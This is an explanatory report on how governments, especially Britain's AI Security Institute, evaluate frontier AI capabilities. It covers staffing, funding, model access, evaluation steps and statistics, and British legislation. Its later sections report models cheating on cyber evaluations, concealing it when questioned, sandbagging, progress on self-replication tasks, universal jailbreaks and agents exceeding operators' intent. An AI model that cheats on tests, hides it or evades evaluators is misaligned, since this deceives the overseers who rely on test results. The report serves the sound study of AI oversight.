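# Government capacity to evaluate AI capabilities: staff, money, risk taxonomies and sector expertise

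## What a regulator has to be able to find out

In government evaluation of AI capabilities, public bodies check for themselves what advanced AI models can do. Their main tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities, especially those that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a weapon. The models of most concern are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies build them, and in 2023 most of the testing took place inside those companies. That November, Britain set up the first state body to evaluate advanced AI, and the UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that nobody outside the companies could verify their results. The United States, Japan and Canada soon announced similar institutes.

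A government with duties over AI needs to know which models exist, including those that a company uses only internally; what they can do when skilled people use them; whether their safeguards work; and what all this means in a hospital, a bank or a police force. The developer is better placed than anyone else to answer most of these questions.

### What developers know and officials do not

Developers know what data went into a model, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as trade secrecy and security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A regulator who tests a public product may therefore be testing a system much less capable than the most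 advanced ones.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a regulator can be unable to start enforcing a law because it lacks the facts to show that the law covers a company. Coverage may depend on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator often can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York's law on frontier models partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement. California's law creates no register of covered developers, so the state has to identify them itself.

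More disclosure helps only up to a point, because an agency also has to be able to understand what it gets. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and people seeking evidence lack, including the model, its data, internal documents, usage logs and the engineering tools for analysing any of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an overseer may be unable to process what a company has disclosed, and that this problem grows as models improve while the overseer's ability stays roughly the same.

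Officials cannot rely on journals alone, because published evaluations tend to test models that are behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models in 12,668 published evaluations lay behind the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on a general capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a test date, so the overall figure depends heavily on estimated dates. Among 746 papers that did give one, the tested models were still behind, but by a smaller gap of 3.5 points.

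Most governments still rely on developers' own assessments. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 rely on self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some do both.

### Capture through information

This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which special interests bend public decisions to their own ends. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, distinguishes three forms. Material capture works through donations and jobs. Cultural capture occurs when officials identify with people in the industry. Information capture occurs when a company floods an agency with technical material, or hands over only the material that suits it, and the agency cannot tell. This can happen without corruption, because an agency short of staff and money relies more on the firms it oversees.

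Information capture in AI has more theory than evidence behind it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets (proposed rules and requests for information) about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is evidence against the idea that companies bury officials in technical material. Companies could still capture officials by getting them to accept claims without citations, on the company's own authority, and claims about an unreleased model are the hardest for anyone else to check. Companies also have lobbying, the press and congressional testimony, which the data don't cover.

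Moving AI evaluation from government to private verifiers does not in itself reduce dependence on the companies. That requires someone who can check a company's claims without its help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise, and makes the case for private governance. But private verifiers start from the same position, because according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees.

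A government's capacity to evaluate AI depends mostly on people. Much of the current debate about it goes back to *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which compared AI rules in the EU, the US and China with the technical methods then available and found that the rules relied on tools that did not exist. For example, the EU's AI Act required developers of the most powerful models to run evaluations with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but for many risks nobody had built an evaluation. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US federal standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

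Reuel and her co-authors also argued that a regulator needs technical staff to set priorities, turn them into requirements that someone can verify, and enforce them. Yet in US graduation data from 2017, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% into companies. They doubted that outsourcing would solve the shortage, since capable auditors were scarce too and standards bodies draw most of their contributors from industry. The graduation data are old, and they conceded that there was little direct evidence on how prepared governments were. Several governments have since built teams, so there is now more evidence.

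### Regulator, testing institute, outside evaluator

Regulators, government testing institutes and outside evaluators have different powers, though public debate often conflates them. A regulator can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A government testing institute examines models but cannot compel anyone to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is such a body. Its founding document states that it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. Outside evaluators are separate from both the developer and the government. They may be companies, charities or university groups, and they may test models or audit a developer's practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a demanding standard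 for this role, with rigorous checks of both the systems and the developer's safety claims, and deep, secure access to non-public information.

The term "third-party evaluation" is confusing because AISI uses it for its own work, and it is also the usual term for what private auditors do.

A developer can refuse access to a testing institute that has no legal powers, or withhold a particular model from it. A regulator can require access but may have no staff able to interpret what it receives. State testers have one advantage over any private group, which is access to classified information about weapons and hostile actors. The UK government gave this as the reason only governments could run some national security tests.

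A tester needs more than separation from the company to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: freedom to choose methods and report findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to sustain the work. It also distinguishes control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, meaning computing power, data, money and access to the model. In the twelve African projects studied, evaluators who designed the test but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. A rich country's institute can buy its own computers, but it shares some of the same weakness if its access to unreleased models depends on goodwill.

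### A capability evaluation, step by step

A government may want to know whether a new model would help an amateur criminal break into a hospital's network. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how a state tester would find out in practice.

The work starts with a **threat model**, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about and who would cause it. Without one, a regulator can't link a test score to a particular harm. For the hospital, the steps might be stealing a password, moving around the network and locking the patient records. Writing a threat model takes somebody who knows how real attackers work and where they usually get stuck, and the details are often secret.

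**Task design** turns links in that chain into tests. In a "capture the flag" task, the tester hides a piece of text on a target computer and the model has to find it, which makes success easy to verify. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a stand-in and then have to show that performance on it reflects the dangerous ability. Tests also need to cover different areas of a field. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one area was not enough to judge how much help a model could give. Specialists in the field need to design the tasks with people who know how to build tests.

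**Elicitation**, the work of getting a model's best performance, falls to machine-learning engineers. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar problems, get around its refusals and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, see the results and try again. The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Engineers need access that ordinary customers lack, including to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also have to keep practice tasks separate from test tasks, or they will overstate what the model can do.

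**Scoring** is simple when there is a flag to find. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking scheme, which they or another AI model apply. AISI calibrates its automatic graders against human experts' marks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output. NIST has used statistical models to calculate more exact margins of error for the scores of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks.

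A model's score of 40% on a test is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on it. The **human baseline** is the score that people of a stated skill level reach on the same test. It changes with how long they have, whether they may use the internet, and whether they have any reason to try hard. A more direct method is the uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It comes closest to answering the question about the amateur and the hospital, but it is slow and takes careful design. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, it appears only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations. Uplift studies require skill in running experiments on people, which is more common among psychologists and medical researchers than among software engineers.

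**Interpretation** means working out what the scores imply outside the test. If the model manages three links of the chain and fails at the fourth, somebody who knows hospital systems has to judge whether a hospital's ordinary defences would stop it and whether an amateur would notice when the model was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

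The last step is the **decision** to release the model, delay it, add safeguards or do nothing. AISI aims to set thresholds beforehand, so that everyone knows which result should trigger which action. Without them, a worrying result only starts an argument about how serious it is. This step needs officials and lawyers who know what the law allows and can act on incomplete evidence. If the tester has no powers and no regulator steps in, the developer decides.

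All of this work has to be done before a model is released. AISI's pilot scheme had three tiers. The first was automated testing, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A surprising result led to another one to two weeks of tests with more manual work. The most serious cases led to several weeks of probing by experts and perhaps an uplift study. To save time, the team wrote and reviewed its plans, including the format of the report, before it received the model. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of testing institutes, has since published step-by-step guidance for third-party evaluators.

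### What a test can show

If a model reproducibly breaks into a test network, it has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test, unless there was a marking error or a leaked answer. Failure is harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

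Part of the problem is arithmetic. Take a model that attempts a task 10 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. To find the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set the chance of ten failures at 5% and solve for p:

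(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures out of ten are thus compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 26%. With a model like that, a criminal who could make ten attempts would succeed at least once in 95% of cases. More attempts tighten the bound, roughly in line with 3 divided by the number of attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible (95%, one-sided) |
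|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a remaining 1% success rate matters depends on the threat model. Someone who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A test that finds no failures still provides some evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much. It compares two hypotheses, that a model produces some harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. With 520 test prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, finding no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as observing a single failure, since harm that common should have shown up. At 1 in 100,000, a single failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as finding none. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore certify that common faults are absent, but they are close to useless for rare, catastrophic ones.

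Kaur proposes tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A hypothetical red team, a group of experts who attack the model, might break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm. The percentages are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that a government with limited money should hire skilled attackers before it commissions longer question sets.

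The arithmetic also assumes that the testers got the best performance out of the model, which is the less reliable assumption. In an early example given by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in one benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test would never have revealed this. A bound of 26%, or of 1%, holds for the model as the testers set it up, and somebody else may set it up better. Models can also underperform during tests, which is called sandbagging and has been seen in experiments. Nor can tests cover routes to harm that nobody thought of.

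For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle a more attainable standard, which is that testers need only be better than the likely attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a hostile state. The skill a government's engineers need therefore depends on which attackers its threat model names. Barnett and Thiergart see no such standard for models that might act on their own against their operators' wishes, because a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. AISI is also cautious and considers the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe.

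### Evaluations, a list of risks and knowledge of the field

To make a defensible decision about a possible AI harm, a government needs to be able to run evaluations or judge other people's. It needs a risk taxonomy, which is an ordered list of the harms it looks for, each defined distinctly from the others. It also needs sector expertise, which is knowledge of the fields where AI may do harm or be useful, such as virology, banking or policing.

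An agency that cannot evaluate AI systems knows which risks concern it but cannot check for them. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) describes this problem in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. The national authorities know the rules but, depending on the country, have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, so they can ask whether a system is robust but have to accept someone else's answer.

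Without a sound taxonomy, testers measure whatever is easy to measure and may never test for a danger that was put in the wrong category. Reuel and her co-authors give the example of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp its risks. The software ended up in a low-risk category and so escaped closer scrutiny, though scarce resources and pressure from industry also played a part.

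Without sector expertise, officials may learn very little from test figures, even if the figures are all correct. A testing team can establish on its own that a model correctly answers 80% of a set of virology questions, but it needs a virologist to judge whether the other 20% cover the problems that would stop a beginner in the laboratory.

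## Britain's AI Security Institute: building a testing team inside government

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then in charge of AI policy, had one AI researcher, as Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth, a technology investor, had joined the government that month and became the institute's chair. In February 2024 the institute reported that it had hired 23 researchers since October and had begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical staff, and in 2026 it put the number at over 100. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives a figure of roughly 100 employees of all kinds, so the exact size is uncertain.

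### Hiring for a start-up inside a ministry

The institute began with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's personal interest in AI. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and they told him the pace of AI development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the leading developers also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI therefore started with money and a promise of access, which a new unit low down in a ministry would have struggled to get. It stayed linked to Downing Street through Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer in 2024 and also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board.

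Hogarth described the aim as "a startup inside the government". The team would release tools and results early, then improve them, and recruit heavily from outside the civil service. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who lead the research, had between them run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI also needed people who knew how to get things done in government. Nate Burnikell, for example, was a civil servant who had worked on the Covid-19 and Ukraine taskforces before he led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official UK government biography.

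Pay is the hardest part of this to copy. According to The Star, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for a civil servant, but many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some called their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to spend their whole careers there. Even if 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5m, or 22% of the institute's annual budget, before pensions and other employment costs. The pay ceiling therefore probably limits hiring more than the budget does.

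In May 2024 AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco to work more closely with the US government and to recruit people who would not move to London.

### Money, computers and access

AISI receives £66m a year. The Star puts the government's total backing at £360m, which presumably includes money for future years, since it would last about five and a half years at that rate. Most recently, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m in October 2026 for testing, research and developing technical standards, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate.

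The institute also has priority use of more than £1.5bn worth of public computing, in the national AI Research Resource and the government's supercomputing programme. It shares these machines with universities. They help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and with research that examines a model's internal workings. They help less with unreleased models, which normally run on the developer's own computers.

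AISI gives more than £15m in grants to outside researchers. Grants let it draw on specialists it could not hire or would not need full-time. Its funding programmes received thousands of proposals in 2025.

Access to unreleased models is the one input that the government cannot buy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all gave AISI models to test in its first year. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes how these ties became more formal. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each including a commitment to work with AISI, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind provided for shared data and joint publications. The companies also benefit from the testing. When AISI attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against biological misuse, it found dozens of weaknesses that the companies could then work on.

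### Models tested and tools released

AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and more than 30 by October 2025. The work included automated question sets, attacks by specialists and uplift studies with novices or computer science students. AISI's staff also showed that they could get strong performance out of models, which many testers find difficult. In May 2024, software agents they had built ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. In a later experiment, two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved set-up processed only about 13% as much text as an unoptimised one.

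The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a software library for running evaluations, which it released for free in May 2024. In November it added dozens of ready-made tests. Other governments, companies and universities now use Inspect and related tools, including one for hacking tests. Shared software makes it easier for another team to repeat a test and spares smaller governments the cost of building their own software. It also gives AISI some influence that doesn't depend on any company's permission.

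Having testers on staff lets ministers act quickly. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, ministers warned companies about cyber attacks and cited AISI's results on the model in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published two years of results together. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its main findings on hacking and on autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks unaided, were as follows:

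| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Self-replication tasks completed | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

An apprentice here is someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete a cyber task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

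The length of a task is the time experts estimate a human expert would need to complete it. AISI took this method from METR, a non-profit evaluator. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts was doubling about every eight months or faster. The time estimates are rough, and AISI ran most tasks only ten times on each model. That is too few to rule out occasional success on a single task, though averages over many tasks are more reliable.

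Success on separate tasks did not mean a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network, where a model had to find nine hidden pieces of text by completing a long series of steps. The report gives results for the first three. Models were getting better at finding the first, which was the easiest, but rarely found the second or third.

The self-replication figures also need to be read with care, because they come from 11 simplified tasks that a model might have to complete to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud service. The best models were good at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping the copy running. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

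These findings were soon out of date. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, cited AISI tests published that May. They showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above even that trend. Doubling every five months makes tasks 5.3 times as long after a year, compared with 2.8 times at the December figure of eight months. An official who had planned around the earlier figure would have badly underestimated what models could do within months.

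The public report also does not compare named models or developers, so a bank or hospital could not use it to choose a product, and it leaves out the details of the most dangerous tests. It does include some results that are awkward for the industry. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, meaning a method of getting past the model's safeguards that works on many different harmful requests.

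### What the companies can withhold

Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The number of models tested does not show how many AISI requested but did not receive. Developers have cooperated well so far. For example, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, though Anthropic was free to refuse.

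Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods and safety decisions but withhold training data and techniques. The institute would then know a lot about what a finished model can do, but much less about why it can do it or what the next model is likely to do.

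Access alone would not let AISI hold a company to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which has three conditions: someone must be able to see what the company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. AISI partly meets the first condition, with the companies' consent, but has no power to meet the other two.

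Members of Parliament have reached a similar view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of controls on models that companies use internally, and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

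### A remit that ministers can change

No statute defines AISI's purpose, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. In its 2023 founding paper, the UK government planned tests for biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination, as well as for weapons, hacking and loss of control. After AISI's name changed in February 2025, its interim director, Beaumont, welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit". AISI's current examples of its research areas include human influence and society's resilience to AI, but not bias, discrimination or privacy.

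The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called the change a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because "security" suggests defence against an attacker, while "safety" also covers systems that fail on their own. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute worried more about closer ties with the Ministry of Defence, because AI models have security weaknesses that could make them dangerous in military use.

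The first concern has proved only partly right. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", and AISI has kept testing for loss of control. His statement also committed the institute to testing models from any country, open or closed. AISI has continued to study AI's effects on people too, including in a persuasion experiment with more than 76,000 participants. A team of about 100 can reasonably concentrate on a few severe harms. The narrower focus is a greater loss for work on harms such as discrimination, which the state's best-equipped AI testers no longer list among their priorities.

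In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, but other parts of AI policy went to the business and culture ministries (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) warned that AI policy might now be spread too thinly for anyone to manage. A consultant who works with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

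AISI's ministry and leadership both changed within about ten weeks. In August Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

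Parliament's oversight of the institute is also weak. Byrne (2026), chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away. The reorganisation may explain some of the delay. AISI did give evidence at a hearing in October, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

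### Testers from the companies they test

AISI could hardly have built its team without hiring from the industry, because few other people know how to train and test frontier models. The danger is cultural capture, where evaluators share the industry's assumptions and so judge its models less independently. Someone in a temporary government post may also hope for a job at a company whose model they are testing.

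Hogarth dealt with his conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic, an early investment that would now be worth far more. Selling shares cannot remove conflicts that arise from friendships or future job prospects. Barring staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave would reduce the risk of such conflicts, but it would make recruitment harder for an employer that already pays far less than its competitors.

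AISI's published work shows little sign of leniency. It has reported serious weaknesses in every leading model, and in 2026 its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. However, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the private reports are as frank as the public ones.

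### The case for a tester without powers

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI benefits from having no regulatory powers, because a company can show it a weakness and get help with fixing it without risking a fine or a delayed release. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's attack teams, told the New York Times that developers try to repair the faults his team finds and then report back.

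A body without legal duties can also change its methods quickly. AISI added tests for self-replication and deliberate underperformance as concern about them grew. A regulator whose test results could block a product would have to define its tests in advance and defend them in court. It would probably also have to declare some models acceptable, which AISI refuses to do. Hogarth's 2024 report also argued that premature or overly broad regulation can damage innovation.

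These are good reasons not to let AISI decide which models may be released, but weaker reasons to deny it a right of access. Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models to AISI for testing and leave enforcement to another body. Cooperative companies would lose little, and an uncooperative one could no longer opt out. Such a law might make companies more guarded in what they volunteer, though Britain has no experience to show how much.

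In November 2024 AISI leaders Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a statutory basis, calling it a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work.

### Where British legislation stands

That plan has not become law. In July 2025 the government was still promising an AI bill when Clark answered a question in Parliament about compulsory testing before release (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By May 2026 a minister was instead emphasising existing rules that apply where people use AI, along with some voluntary requirements (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

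That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a legal requirement, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

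On 30 November Burnham chose to seek an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill in the announcement is on cyber security and covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The government did not propose a legal right for AISI to test models.

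In a letter to the prime minister published the same day, AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

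## Keeping tests valid and safe: lessons from Britain's 2026 evaluations

A government has to keep spending on its evaluation suite, the set of tests it runs on each new model. Models improve until they pass every test, so staff have to keep building harder ones. Models also cheat, so staff have to check the results. They can often do more than a test shows if they get more computing time, which means paying for longer runs. AISI met all of these problems in 2026. In July it also had a serious safety failure, when models it was testing acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

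### Tests that models outgrow

The models in AISI's December 2025 report rarely got beyond the first stage of a cyber range. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

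AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. It took five months of work (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

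The result is a limited guide to real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78% (one-sided 95% confidence). Testers can still use Zero Energy to show that a new model is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can no longer use its pass rate to show that a new model is better. They can compare models on speed and cost for a while, but then they need another range. The length of cyber task that models can complete doubles about every five months, so a range that is hard enough when its designers start work may be too easy by the time they finish.

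Refreshing an old test is quicker. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. The same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt test could again be used to distinguish between models. Some of the difference in scores may be due to older flaws appearing in the model's training data. If so, the rebuilt test will also become outdated as its flaws enter the training data of later models.

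Old test results can mislead people who didn't run the test. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC warned after Zero Energy that an organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

### Models that cheat

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. AISI does not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. A model that looks up the answer online may get the same mark as one that can do the work, so cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is.

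AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, looked for cheating in five models on its cyber tasks. All five tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If each model had 475 runs, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports, the five models' rates add up to about 260 attempts in 2,375 runs, or about one run in nine. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI concluded that training methods matter a great deal.

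AISI found these cases by having another language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating they had found by hand to see how much it missed. It can still miss some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was much less reliable. They did not consistently admit it, and they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of written reasoning because it did not have full access to theirs. A tester that depends on developers to grant access voluntarily may therefore lack evidence it needs to check its results.

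AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results, though it cannot count cheating it missed. This checking slows the work down when developers are releasing models quickly, and it doesn't always make the results reliable. For example, AISI reports that cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

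### How much computing a test allows

A tight limit on computing, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers usually cap how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, found that testers needed large token limits to see what recent models could do. A broader, later study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cyber security.

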